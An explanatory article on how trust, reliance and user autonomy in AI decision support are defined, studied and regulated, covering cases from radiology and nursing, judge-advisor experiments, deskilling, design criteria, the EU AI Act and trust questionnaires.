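# Measuring the trustworthiness of AI decision support and its effect on human autonomy over time

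## What do trust, reliance and autonomy mean when an AI system gives advice?

AI decision support is software that gives a person advice on a decision that the person still makes and is responsible for. For example, a hospital system warns a nurse that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A judge deciding on parole sees a risk score, and a recruiter sees a shortlist that a program has drawn from several hundred applications. Research on these systems grew out of work on autopilots and factory controls and now spans engineering, psychology, computer science and philosophy. Much of it examines how well people decide with such a system. Fewer studies examine how years of advice affect the people who take it, including whether they can still judge for themselves and act on their own values.

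A single diagnosis can show the differences between trust, reliance and autonomy. In 2019, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months observing radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). One radiologist, called Dr. T in the paper, was checking a CT scan for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancerous. He first read the images alone, because regulators had cleared the hospital's AI tool only for use after the doctor's own reading. He then displayed the tool's results, which circled three spots he had not flagged but gave no reasons. Dr. T re-examined each spot, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

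Whether the tool deserved Dr. T's trust depends on the tool and the people behind it: how often its marks are right, on which patients, and who checks. Published research found that tools of this kind had about the same detection rate as radiologists, and in 2026 Knowable Magazine described radiology AI as matching or exceeding physicians. Whether Dr. T did trust the tool is a question about his state of mind, and his colleagues differed on that. One asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?", while another thought the tool "mission-critical". Whether he followed it is a question about his behaviour, and he did so two times out of three. Whether he could read scans as well if the hospital switched the tool off is a question about his unaided performance, which one good diagnosis does not answer.

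The four do not rise and fall together. The same hospital had AI tools for breast cancer and bone age that also had high reported performance and gave no explanations. Lebovitz and colleagues observed that the radiologists dutifully displayed these tools' results, then mostly ignored them or accepted them without much reflection.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Much of this research takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. The review defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Both conditions matter because someone who can check every answer without effort, or who loses nothing if the answer is wrong, does not need trust.

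Lee and See arrived at this definition by comparing earlier ones. Some writers had defined trust as an expectation about what another party will do. The most widely used definition, from organisational research, was a willingness to be vulnerable to that party. Others defined trust as the vulnerable position itself, which is the result of something a person has done. Lee and See organised these definitions using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They separated the two because workload, self-confidence and the effort of using a machine also affect what people do, and a researcher who calls the behaviour "trust" will mistake those influences for trust.

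Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine at all. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) recounts that some hold trust is simply reliance, while others think it involves something more, so that we may rely on a boat to stay afloat without trusting it in the full sense. Experiments can proceed without settling this, because people report the attitude Lee and See describe toward machines whether or not it counts as trust.

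Trustworthiness differs from trust because it does not depend on what the user feels. It consists of the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that justify relying on it for a given use. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who build or manage AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions. Asked to define trust and trustworthy AI in their own words, four of the first group made this distinction. One called trust a "human reaction" and tied trustworthiness to features of the system. Another thought trustworthiness depended less on the AI than on the organisation that makes it. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common either view is, but the second is a useful correction to the habit of judging trustworthiness by an accuracy score.

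Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted too little and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See, who cite both cases, also describe the resolution and functional specificity of trust. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, such as when a doctor trusts a tool that errs once in a hundred scans about as much as one that errs once in five. It has high functional specificity when a person trusts some functions of a system and not others. For example, a radiologist might reasonably trust a tool to find nodules but not to identify which are malignant.

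### When trust and reliance come apart

Reliance is the observable use of a system's advice in a decision. It often follows trust, but people can also rely on advice they distrust. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure that the algorithm had failed to allow for the patient's leukaemia, but she drew blood anyway, at some risk of infection to the patient. The test came back negative. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of June 2023, she believed that overriding the alert required a physician's approval and could bring disciplinary action if she was wrong. The hospital replied that its protocols were recommendations, and that nurses faced discipline only for acting blatantly against standards of care. Whichever account is right, she followed the alert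 because of what she believed the rules required, not because she trusted the system.

Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, faced a similar alert but did not follow it. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids on an elderly woman, as the sepsis protocol required. Hart had seen her dialysis catheter, feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, and refused. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a physician overheard the argument and ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart and Beebe both distrusted their alerts, but a log of their actions would record only Beebe as relying on one.

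Besides rules, fear of embarrassment can lead people to use a source they do not trust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated human experts as the better source but still went to AI more often. One said they knew the AI made mistakes, "but I can check it privately without anyone judging me".

The opposite case, trust without reliance, is more ordinary. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also say that they trust a system but then, as *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) notes, rely on themselves for the final decision.

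Neither measure can therefore replace the other. One practitioner whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed was willing to infer that people still trusted the product as long as they used it and did not complain much. By that test, a nurse who follows every alert she doesn't believe, without complaining, counts as a trusting user. Three other practitioners warned against this inference.

Reliance is appropriate when a person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice because they can tell the two apart. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, so more reliance is not always better. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) classifies this as mere compliance. That person will also follow the system when it is wrong.

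### Autonomy

Autonomy is a property of a person, unlike trust and reliance, which describe how a person relates to a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), last revised in August 2025, describes it as the capacity to be one's own person and to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, not the product of manipulation. Accounts of autonomy usually require both competence and authenticity. Competence means having the abilities needed to govern oneself, such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity means that the values and desires behind a person's actions are really their own.

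Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply the pair to people who use decision support. Competence here means being able to judge well in one's field, and they stress that this includes knowing when one may be wrong. A damaged shovel looks and feels damaged, and radiologists learn to notice when a patient's breathing has spoiled an MRI image. But an AI system's wrong answers generally look just like its right ones, so the user gets no cue to stop and think. On this view, a doctor who uses such a system can lose some competence immediately, even though she keeps all her medical knowledge, because she cannot tell which of her decisions need a second look.

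Authenticity is harder to define. In an influential account, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that a desire is one's own if one wholeheartedly wants to be moved by it. The standard objection is that manipulation may have produced this endorsement too, along with any further endorsement used to test it. Other philosophers therefore look at how a person came to hold their values. Buijsman and colleagues take this historical approach and propose that a person must at least be able to become aware that their values have shifted, since otherwise they cannot judge whether the change suits who they are.

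A hiring manager could fall short in both ways. Suppose she is committed to treating applicants fairly and uses a program to cut 250 applications to five or six. If the program is biased, she acts against her own values without knowing it. After some years of such shortlists, she might also come to count a career gap against a candidate without noticing that she used to think otherwise. Her decisions would then fit her values, but she would have had no chance to examine where those values came from. Some philosophers would not count this second case as a separate problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts that reduce autonomy to competence, chiefly the capacity to respond to reasons. On those accounts, the manager has lost autonomy only if she has become worse at weighing evidence.

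A person can also lose autonomy in one area and keep it elsewhere. The encyclopedia's example is the addicted smoker, who runs her own life in general but cannot control this one habit. With decision support, a local loss may be worth accepting. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided, but who builds more of what she wants with an assistant, may be better off. Buijsman and colleagues accept such losses for coding and mental arithmetic, but think them much less acceptable for judgement in important decisions or for control over one's values. That is a claim about what matters, so no experiment can establish it. A measured fall in unaided performance shows that someone has lost a skill, but further argument is needed to show that they should mind losing it.

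AI advice can affect the autonomy of both the person who uses the system and the people the decision is about. Vereschak and colleagues call the latter decision subjects, such as patients, loan applicants and defendants, who usually never use the system but live with the outcome. For example, American doctors consult a system called NarxCare before prescribing opioids. It estimates from a patient's history of medication purchases whether the patient may be addicted. That history can include painkillers bought for a pet, so a patient risks going without treatment because the system misread the record. Doctors who prescribe more than the system advises may be labelled overprescribers and put their licences at risk.

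Buijsman and colleagues describe the doctor's position as a loss of autonomy, though that term is debatable. The threat of punishment takes away her freedom to act on her judgement and values without changing them, and philosophers often distinguish freedom from autonomy. The distinction matters in practice because training may restore a doctor's competence but won't remove a rule that punishes her for using it.

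### The judge-advisor experiment

In most experiments on reliance, one party, the judge, gives a first answer, receives advice, and then gives a final answer on which the advisor has no vote. Psychologists developed this design to study how people take advice from each other, and researchers usually trace it to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) points out that the judge's position is very close to that of someone using AI decision support, who receives a recommendation and alone is responsible for the decision.

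In a trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them, and rates her confidence on a seven-point scale. She then sees the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and has to pick out the features the explanation highlighted, which shows that she has read it. After that, she predicts and rates her confidence again.

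Experimenters need a participant's first answer, given before she sees the AI's advice, to tell whether she followed the advice or already agreed with it. They can then see whether she changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them asked for a first answer before giving advice.

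That strength comes with a loss of realism. Participants must answer first, so they have to think before the advice arrives. Dr. T's hospital imposed the same order on him, but a sepsis alert appears whether or not the nurse has formed a view. Participants in the standard design also receive advice without asking for it, whereas people outside the laboratory often choose whether to consult a system and which one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) is a recent exception, because it let participants choose among three advisors or turn them all down. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, and nearly half of the experiments set tasks unrelated to what their participants knew. The results are therefore evidence about how people in general treat advice, and only indirect evidence about how a radiologist with years of training does.

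### Why the time scale matters

A judge-advisor trial ends with the final answer, so it can measure only the immediate benefit of advice. If both of the nodules Dr. T added were real, his patient is better off that day. Over the next five years, the tool might leave his own ability to find nodules unchanged, improve it by showing him what he tends to miss, or make him search less carefully because he expects the tool to circle them. In all three cases, his final diagnoses could look equally good while the tool works, and the difference would show only when it was wrong or out of service.

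Buijsman and colleagues distinguish the effects of advice on competence during use from its long-term effects, and argue that the long-term effects can worsen the immediate ones. A person who practises less loses knowledge and confidence, so she finds it harder to reject a bad recommendation, relies more on the system, and practises even less. They pieced this loop together from separate findings in several professions and did not observe all of it in one group of people. Most experiments would not detect it because they score each interaction separately. Raees and Papangelis list how reliance develops over time among the topics that researchers have little explored.

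The system can change as well. Under the American rules in force during the hospital study, a clinical AI tool could not keep learning after regulators approved it, but its vendor could seek approval for a new version. A doctor whose level of trust was right for the old version may keep the same level and so trust the new version too much or too little.

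## Which criteria should decision support meet to preserve autonomy?

Most official criteria for trustworthy AI list properties that a system should have, such as accuracy, security and fairness. Buijsman and colleagues instead derive design requirements by asking how advice could make users less able to govern their own decisions in a particular field, such as diagnosis or hiring.

### How advice could weaken autonomy

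Buijsman and colleagues begin with a distinction the philosopher Martin Heidegger drew between two states of tool use. A carpenter with a good hammer attends to the nail. She attends to the hammer only when something goes wrong with it, and then she stops to work out what. In their account, using a tool skilfully includes switching between these states at the right moment.

Users need a signal to know when to switch. Pilots memorise what to do when each warning light comes on, but in the Boeing 737 Max accidents they did not know what was failing or how to correct it. AI systems also fail in patterns, but users rarely see these patterns. For example, systems become less reliable on cases unlike those they learned from, and image recognisers that rely on colour and texture mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas. Confidence scores are of limited help, because small changes to an image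 can lead a system to give a badly wrong answer with high confidence. This leaves users with little besides the system's overall accuracy, from which they cannot judge whether to doubt its answer in a particular case.

Missing signals affect autonomy through metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking. Doubt normally prompts a person to slow down, but without a signal it may never arise. Buijsman and colleagues therefore count missing signals as an immediate loss of competence. This step is conceptual, and one could object that it also implies that seeing a doctor makes a patient less autonomous, since she cannot tell which diagnoses are wrong either. Few people would accept that. The argument is more convincing for professionals whose job is to check the advice.

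The next part concerns competence over years. Buijsman and colleagues distinguish cognitive deskilling, in which people lose the knowledge and practice they need to judge well, from metacognitive deskilling, in which they lose confidence in their unaided judgement. The two can occur separately, since an auditor might still be able to spot a suspicious account but defer to the software because she no longer believes she can. The evidence they cite varies a good deal in strength because it includes both financial professionals' own reports and comparisons between auditors.

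Buijsman and colleagues worry more about unnoticed value shifts than about lost skills, because skills are easier to recover, sometimes just by removing the system. Someone whose values have shifted may see nothing to repair, and if she does notice the shift, she has to choose between two sets of values that both feel like hers. Buijsman and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people outside the West, since large language models tend to reflect American norms. The concern about values is the most speculative part of their argument. A few experiments found that people took on a system's bias, in one case mostly without noticing that the system was biased, but the claim that such shifts accumulate over years is a hypothesis.

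### Failure warnings

To supply the missing signal, Buijsman and colleagues recommend defeaters, which are pieces of information that give the user a reason to doubt a conclusion. They would also welcome good explanations of the system's answers, but they think current techniques fall short, because tests have found that users who receive explanations are no better at rejecting wrong answers.

They describe two kinds of defeater. An undermining defeater gives evidence that the system is unreliable in this case. For example, software can compare a patient's scan with the scans the system was trained on and warn the doctor if the patient's scan is an outlier. An undercutting defeater, as they define it, gives evidence for a different conclusion. Their example is NarxCare, an opioid-risk system that can wrongly treat painkillers bought for a pet as a sign of addiction. A second program could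 highlight prescriptions from vets, or the clinic could have a procedure for hearing the patient's explanation and asking for proof. The requirement applies to the clinic as well as to the system because such a procedure needs no new software.

These labels differ from the philosopher John Pollock's, which are the usual ones in epistemology, the study of knowledge. Suppose a wall looks red. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking it is red, but it could still be red. Pollock called such information an undercutting defeater. If the painter tells you she painted it white, you have a reason to think it is not red, which he called a rebutting defeater. Buijsman and colleagues' undermining is close to Pollock's undercutting, and their definition of undercutting is close to his rebutting. Their example of a patient who buys painkillers for her dog arguably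 fits Pollock's definition of undercutting better than their own, since she could still be addicted. The vet's prescription shows only that the purchases are poor evidence of addiction.

A doctor who is warned that a score is unreliable should go back to her own assessment, and may still reach the same answer, whereas a doctor who is given evidence for a different answer should usually move towards it. A test that counts only changed decisions would therefore undervalue warnings about reliability.

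Both kinds have limits. An outlier detector will miss errors on ordinary-looking cases, and a check for vets' prescriptions works only because someone anticipated prescriptions for pets. Warnings that appear too often carry little information, as with the frequent sepsis alerts that nurses receive. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for the benefits of defeaters is still lacking.

### Roles, training and friction

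Usually, the person and the system work on the same task and the person corrects the system. Buijsman and colleagues consider this a poor role for a human because errors are hard to spot, attention drifts when errors are rare, and the person gets less practice at the task. They recommend giving the person and the system separate work. In one arrangement for breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and the patient goes for further tests if either finds something suspicious. In some cars, the system nudges the wheel and changes the pedal pressure, but the driver still does all the driving.

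Slosser, Aasa and Olsen, in *Trustworthy AI*, make a similar proposal for public administration but argue for it differently. They observe that a caseworker may wrongly trust a machine or wrongly override it, so her presence does not guarantee a good decision. They suggest parallel human and machine tracks with some blinding.

Separating the person's judgement from the AI system's has drawbacks. The screening arrangement saves work because standard practice uses two radiologists and the AI system replaces one of them. Where one person already does the job alone, she would still have to do all of it, so adding an AI system saves no work. The radiologist in the screening arrangement also does not see the AI system's output before she decides, so this strict form of the criterion protects her judgement but gives her no decision support.

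Some tasks are hard to divide between a person and an AI system. For example, a programmer and a coding assistant usually have to work on the same code. For these tasks, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the system, modelled on the refresher training that pilots and doctors already do. They think it matters most for high-stakes tasks and for people who are still learning. They say it is an open question whether practice also helps people notice a system's errors.

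To protect users' values, Buijsman and colleagues recommend friction, a deliberate interruption that makes the user stop and reflect. For instance, a hiring program could ask a manager how much a career gap should count before it shows her the shortlist, and later show her how her answers have changed over the years. They expect people who become aware of a shift in their values to be better able to accept or reject it, but say this needs more research.

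Buijsman and colleagues also propose that systems adapt to each user's values, so that the user's values do not drift towards the system's. This is harder to defend, because a manager who is prejudiced against older applicants would get a system adapted to her prejudice, which would harm those applicants. They note that personalisation has to be weighed against privacy and algorithmic bias.

### Official criteria

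In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which sets out seven requirements: human agency and control, technical reliability and security, protection of personal data, openness about how a system works, fair treatment of different groups, attention to society and the environment, and clear responsibility for the results. The guidelines are not law, but the preamble of the EU's AI Act restates all seven, as Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues note in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*. "Human agency" comes closest to autonomy as Buijsman and colleagues use the term. None of the seven requires measuring how users change over time.

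The American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites it for a broad view of trustworthiness that covers safety, security, fairness, privacy and transparency as well as reliability. NIST asks organisations to track identified risks over time. A hospital that listed deskilling as a risk would therefore have a reason to test its doctors periodically, but under the framework each hospital decides whether to list it.

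Article 14 of the AI Act, which is binding law, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must deliver a system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept output without thinking.

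In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the consequences of the Act's mention of automation bias. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the legislative history does not explain why. The Act also divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, who builds the system, and the deployer, who uses it, but this division does not match the causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour.

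Awareness of a bias is also a weak requirement. An overseer could know all about automation bias and still accept most of the wrong advice she receives, and Article 14 does not require anyone to check whether she does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to set a standard for effective oversight or for awareness of the bias. The stated purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A user's loss of skill matters under it mainly if it makes her a worse overseer, and it does not require measuring users over time.

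These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write technical standards, and companies that meet them will be presumed to comply with the Act. Those standards could still require tests of how well overseers catch errors.

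Article 14 also does little about pressure from employers. It lets the overseer reject the output, but a doctor who would lose her licence for doing so is not really free to. Article 26(2) helps somewhat. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that it makes deployers responsible for ensuring that overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

### Developers' rules on dependence

General-purpose chatbots also give advice on decisions, and their developers publish rules for how the models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) tells its model Claude not to foster reliance that is against a person's genuine interest. Reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection" is acceptable. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said that they want to improve.

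This test works well for harmless cases. It works less well for value shifts because the influence in question may also have shaped the person's endorsement of the shift, which is the same reason critics doubt Frankfurt's account of authenticity. A person who has stopped weighing evidence for herself might sincerely approve of having stopped. She may also not know what she has lost, and a model with access only to her conversations cannot easily assess how well she decides without it.

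Anthropic has a further standard for advice and information. People can appropriately depend on a source they cannot check themselves, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust is "suitably sensitive to this reliability". This adds a condition to calibrated trust, which is that trust should fall if the source gets worse. The passages on reliance and dependence guide Claude's conduct and do not require anyone to measure users, although researchers have separately looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million Claude conversations.

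OpenAI's equivalent document has changed several times. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), the company aimed, where safe and feasible, to "maximize users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool". Autonomy here largely means freedom to use the product as one likes, and a person can have all of that freedom while her judgement declines. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". That section is closer to a failure warning, but a user cannot tell from a general statement of limits which answer to doubt.

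The current version of OpenAI's public account of how it wants its models to behave dates from 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which OpenAI organises its guidance around five values. One is "human agency", and the others concern following people's intentions, limiting harm, being honest and open, and showing care. The document covers the models' conduct, not the measurement of users. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment. However, emotional attachment differs from reliance on advice, since a person can feel nothing for a chatbot and still let it make all her financial decisions.

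### When good design is not enough

All of these criteria assume that a system which meets them deserves its users' trust. In *Healthy Distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar, Matzner and Scharlau dispute this. They imagine a system that estimates a person's risk of many illnesses and that independent agencies have certified against every requirement. A health insurer then uses it to raise premiums or refuse cover. They argue that the customer has reason to distrust this use of the system because the insurer would profit from overestimating risks, even if it does not do so, and no change to the system's design would remove that reason.

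Healthy distrust is mostly compatible with calibrated trust. A customer would be wrong to distrust accurate scores, but she can believe her score and still distrust what the insurer does with it. Paaßen and colleagues define healthy distrust as a stance towards a particular use of a system in a particular setting, and they hold that trust and distrust of the same system can coexist.

The insurer's customer did not choose the system. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished between taking a risk through one's own decision and facing a danger from someone else's. He thought it made little sense to ask people to trust a danger. The customer is a decision subject, but users can be in a similar position. Suppose a bank gives its financial advisers a tool that favours the bank's own funds. Even if the tool predicts returns very well and comes with excellent warnings, an adviser who wants to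 serve her clients should be wary of it. Goisauf and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 14 academic experts, likewise conclude that trustworthiness depends on the people and institutions around a tool.

Paaßen and colleagues accept that wary people will reject useful systems, but argue that past cases of discrimination, data theft and surveillance justify some delay while people find out what a new use involves. Their argument does not settle how long the delay should last or what evidence should end it.

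They also concede that healthy distrust requires something else to trust. A doctor can reasonably doubt an AI diagnosis if she has enough experience of the disease to trust her own view. This is another reason to protect skills, since a doctor who has lost hers has less basis for informed distrust. Distrust may also achieve little for someone whose employer requires her to follow the system.

### Is some skill loss harmless?

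One objection to a general duty to preserve skills is that losing some skills may be harmless. Many drivers who use satellite navigation could no longer find their way across a city without it, and few of them mind.

Buijsman and colleagues agree in part, and use calculators to show when losing a skill matters. Calculators have weakened people's mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot. AI systems usually lack both features. Learners are also a special case. Children practise arithmetic by hand to develop a feel for numbers that they need later, and programmers who learn to code gain the understanding they need to find faults in code they did not write.

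Whether people need to keep a skill depends on what they use it for as well as on the skill itself. In navigation, a driver whose device sends her the wrong way usually notices and arrives late, but on the ship Royal Majesty nobody noticed for a day that the navigation system had failed. Ship's officers need to be able to establish their position by other means, while most drivers do not.

The objection therefore narrows the training criterion but does not defeat it. A skill deserves protection if the person needs it to catch the system's errors, to cope when the system is unavailable, or to learn something else that matters. People may also value a skill for its own sake, as some drivers do. That gives them a reason to practise it, but it does not justify a regulator requiring them to.

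### Why not simply follow a more accurate system?

A stronger objection concerns systems that are much better than their users. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

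With a gap that large, a physician's own judgement can easily make things worse. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that she rejects, *c* the share of those in which her own diagnosis is right, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she wrongly rejects. Her accuracy with the system is then

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*dc*.

This exceeds *a*, the accuracy she would get by always following the system, only if (1 − *a*)*dc* is greater than *af*. The system gets 17 out of 100 of the very hard cases wrong. If she rejects half of those 17 answers and finds the right diagnosis in 36% of the cases she rejects, she corrects about three errors. She loses that benefit if she also rejects more than three of the 83 correct answers. On the emergency cases, under the same assumptions, she can reject just under 6% of the correct answers before losing the benefit. The real margin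 could be smaller if the cases the system gets wrong are also harder for her, or larger if the system makes mistakes that a physician would easily see.

One reply is that average accuracy does not show whether the system is right in a particular case. Seventeen wrong answers in 100 is a lot in medicine, and a warning that flagged even some of them would let the physician focus her doubt where it is useful. The results also come from simulated cases, and a system may do worse on patients unlike those in the test. These are reasons to provide failure warnings, but not reasons for the physician to trust her own impression over the system's when there is no warning.

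Another reply is that following a better adviser can itself be an exercise of judgement. By Anthropic's standard, a physician keeps her autonomy if she follows the system because she has good evidence that it is accurate, and would stop if that evidence changed. But someone has to notice if the system gets worse, for example after an update. If no physician can diagnose without it, they have to rely on other evidence to reveal its errors, such as biopsies and the later course of an illness. How much unaided skill a hospital needs therefore depends partly on how quickly it learns the true diagnosis.

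Higher accuracy does least to weaken the reply based on values. Unlike a diagnosis, a treatment decision depends partly on what the patient wants. Two people with the same cancer may reasonably choose differently between a longer life and fewer side effects. Diagnosing the disease correctly in 83% of cases does not show that a system is right about that choice. Accuracy also does not resolve the worry about interests, since an insurer could use a very accurate diagnosis against the patient.

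The objection thus succeeds for one kind of decision. The physician should usually follow the system when the answer is a matter of fact, the system's accuracy advantage holds up with real patients, and there is no sign of a problem. Requiring her to form her own view each time would then be hard to justify as a way to improve that day's diagnoses, and would need another reason, such as keeping her able to work when the system fails.

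### What each criterion would look like in practice

Hospitals and employers can check a criterion only if it corresponds to something they can observe. The table gives one possible observation for each criterion and shows whether it requires only a single session or following the same users over time.

| Criterion | Something to observe | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure warnings | How often warnings accompany wrong and right advice, and whether users then reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right | One session |
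| Separate roles | Whether the person records a judgement before seeing the system's output | One session |
| Training that protects skills | Unaided performance on comparable cases, before the system arrives and at intervals afterwards | Years |
| Friction that protects values | How much weight users give to each consideration, whether this changes, and whether they can say that it has | Months or years |
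| Trust that responds to reliability | Whether trust and reliance fall when the system's accuracy falls, for example after an update | Weeks or months |
| Real freedom to reject advice | What happens to people who override the system, including complaints, reviews and sanctions | Months or years |
| No conflict of interest | Who profits from each recommendation, and whether the system's errors tend to favour them | An audit of past recommendations |

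## How is a person's trust in a system measured?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They ask people about it in questionnaires, ask for a quick rating after each piece of advice, or infer it from behaviour. These methods can give different results for the same person, so the choice of method can affect whether a study finds that trust falls when a system gets worse.

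### Questionnaires

Most researchers use questionnaires to measure trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI do so. The most common is the Trust between People and Automation scale, often called the Jian scale, which Jian and two colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

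Researchers get a single score by reversing the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averaging all 12 ratings. This treats distrust as the opposite of trust. Scharowski and colleagues tested that assumption by showing 1,485 participants interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and asking them to fill in the scale. A single dimension did not fit the answers, and two dimensions, trust and distrust, fitted better.

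A single score can hide distrust. Suppose one person rates every statement 6 because she thinks the system is accurate but suspects the company behind it. Another has no opinion and rates every statement 4. Their single scores are 4.3 and 4.0, although only the first person has a reason to be wary. Separate trust and distrust scores would distinguish them. The two-part pattern does not prove that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, since people sometimes answer negatively worded statements differently whatever the topic. But researchers who keep the scores separate can still combine them later.

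The scale's statements also cover different things. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) point out that "The system has integrity" is a belief about the system's trustworthiness, while "I can trust the system" is about trust itself. "I am familiar with the system" is about neither, because a person can trust a system she has never used. Many researchers reword the scale to mention AI, and few check whether the new version still works.

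Newer questionnaires address some of these problems. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) lists one with 19 statements that separates the system's competence from its developers' intentions and from a person's general readiness to trust machines. A shorter one has eight statements, such as "I feel that it works well", and is specific to AI that explains its answers.

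Liebherr and colleagues rate most of these questionnaires as reliable, meaning they give consistent results. Validity, or whether a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure, is harder to establish. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked nurses and physicians how much they trusted each recommendation, how transparent they found it, and how likely they were to act on it. The three answers agreed closely. However, Lee and See's definition separates an attitude from an intention to act, so the average of the three answers mixes the two. The answers may also have agreed because they all reflected a general good or bad impression.

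A general score can also miss differences between situations. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 clinicians, mostly from emergency and intensive care. Of these, 75% would trust AI recommendations for stable patients but only 44% for critically ill ones. The average across the survey's four kinds of patient, about 53%, does not show this difference. The questions were hypothetical, and most respondents had never used AI in clinical practice, so the figures show what clinicians expected, not how they responded to a particular system.

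### Behaviour and repeated ratings

Some researchers measure trust through behaviour, such as how often people agree with a system, how long they take to decide, or how often they check its work. This does not interrupt people or rely on their descriptions of their own attitudes, which may be inaccurate. But people sometimes follow advice they distrust, as Melissa Beebe did with her sepsis alert, so behaviour alone does not measure trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chatbot conversation logs record what users say next but reveal little about what they believe or later decide.

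Some researchers infer trust from heart rate, sweating, brain activity or eye movements. These measurements can track a person continuously, but they are hard to interpret. For example, sweating shows that someone is aroused, which could reflect either trust or anxiety.

Repeated ratings show how trust changes during use. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked participants to work through 30 problems with an AI assistant and rate their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. Giving ratings might change how people behave, so the researchers also ran a group that gave none. When participants disagreed with the assistant, those who gave ratings switched to its answer 49% of the time, compared with 50% for those who gave none, so the ratings seem to have made little difference.

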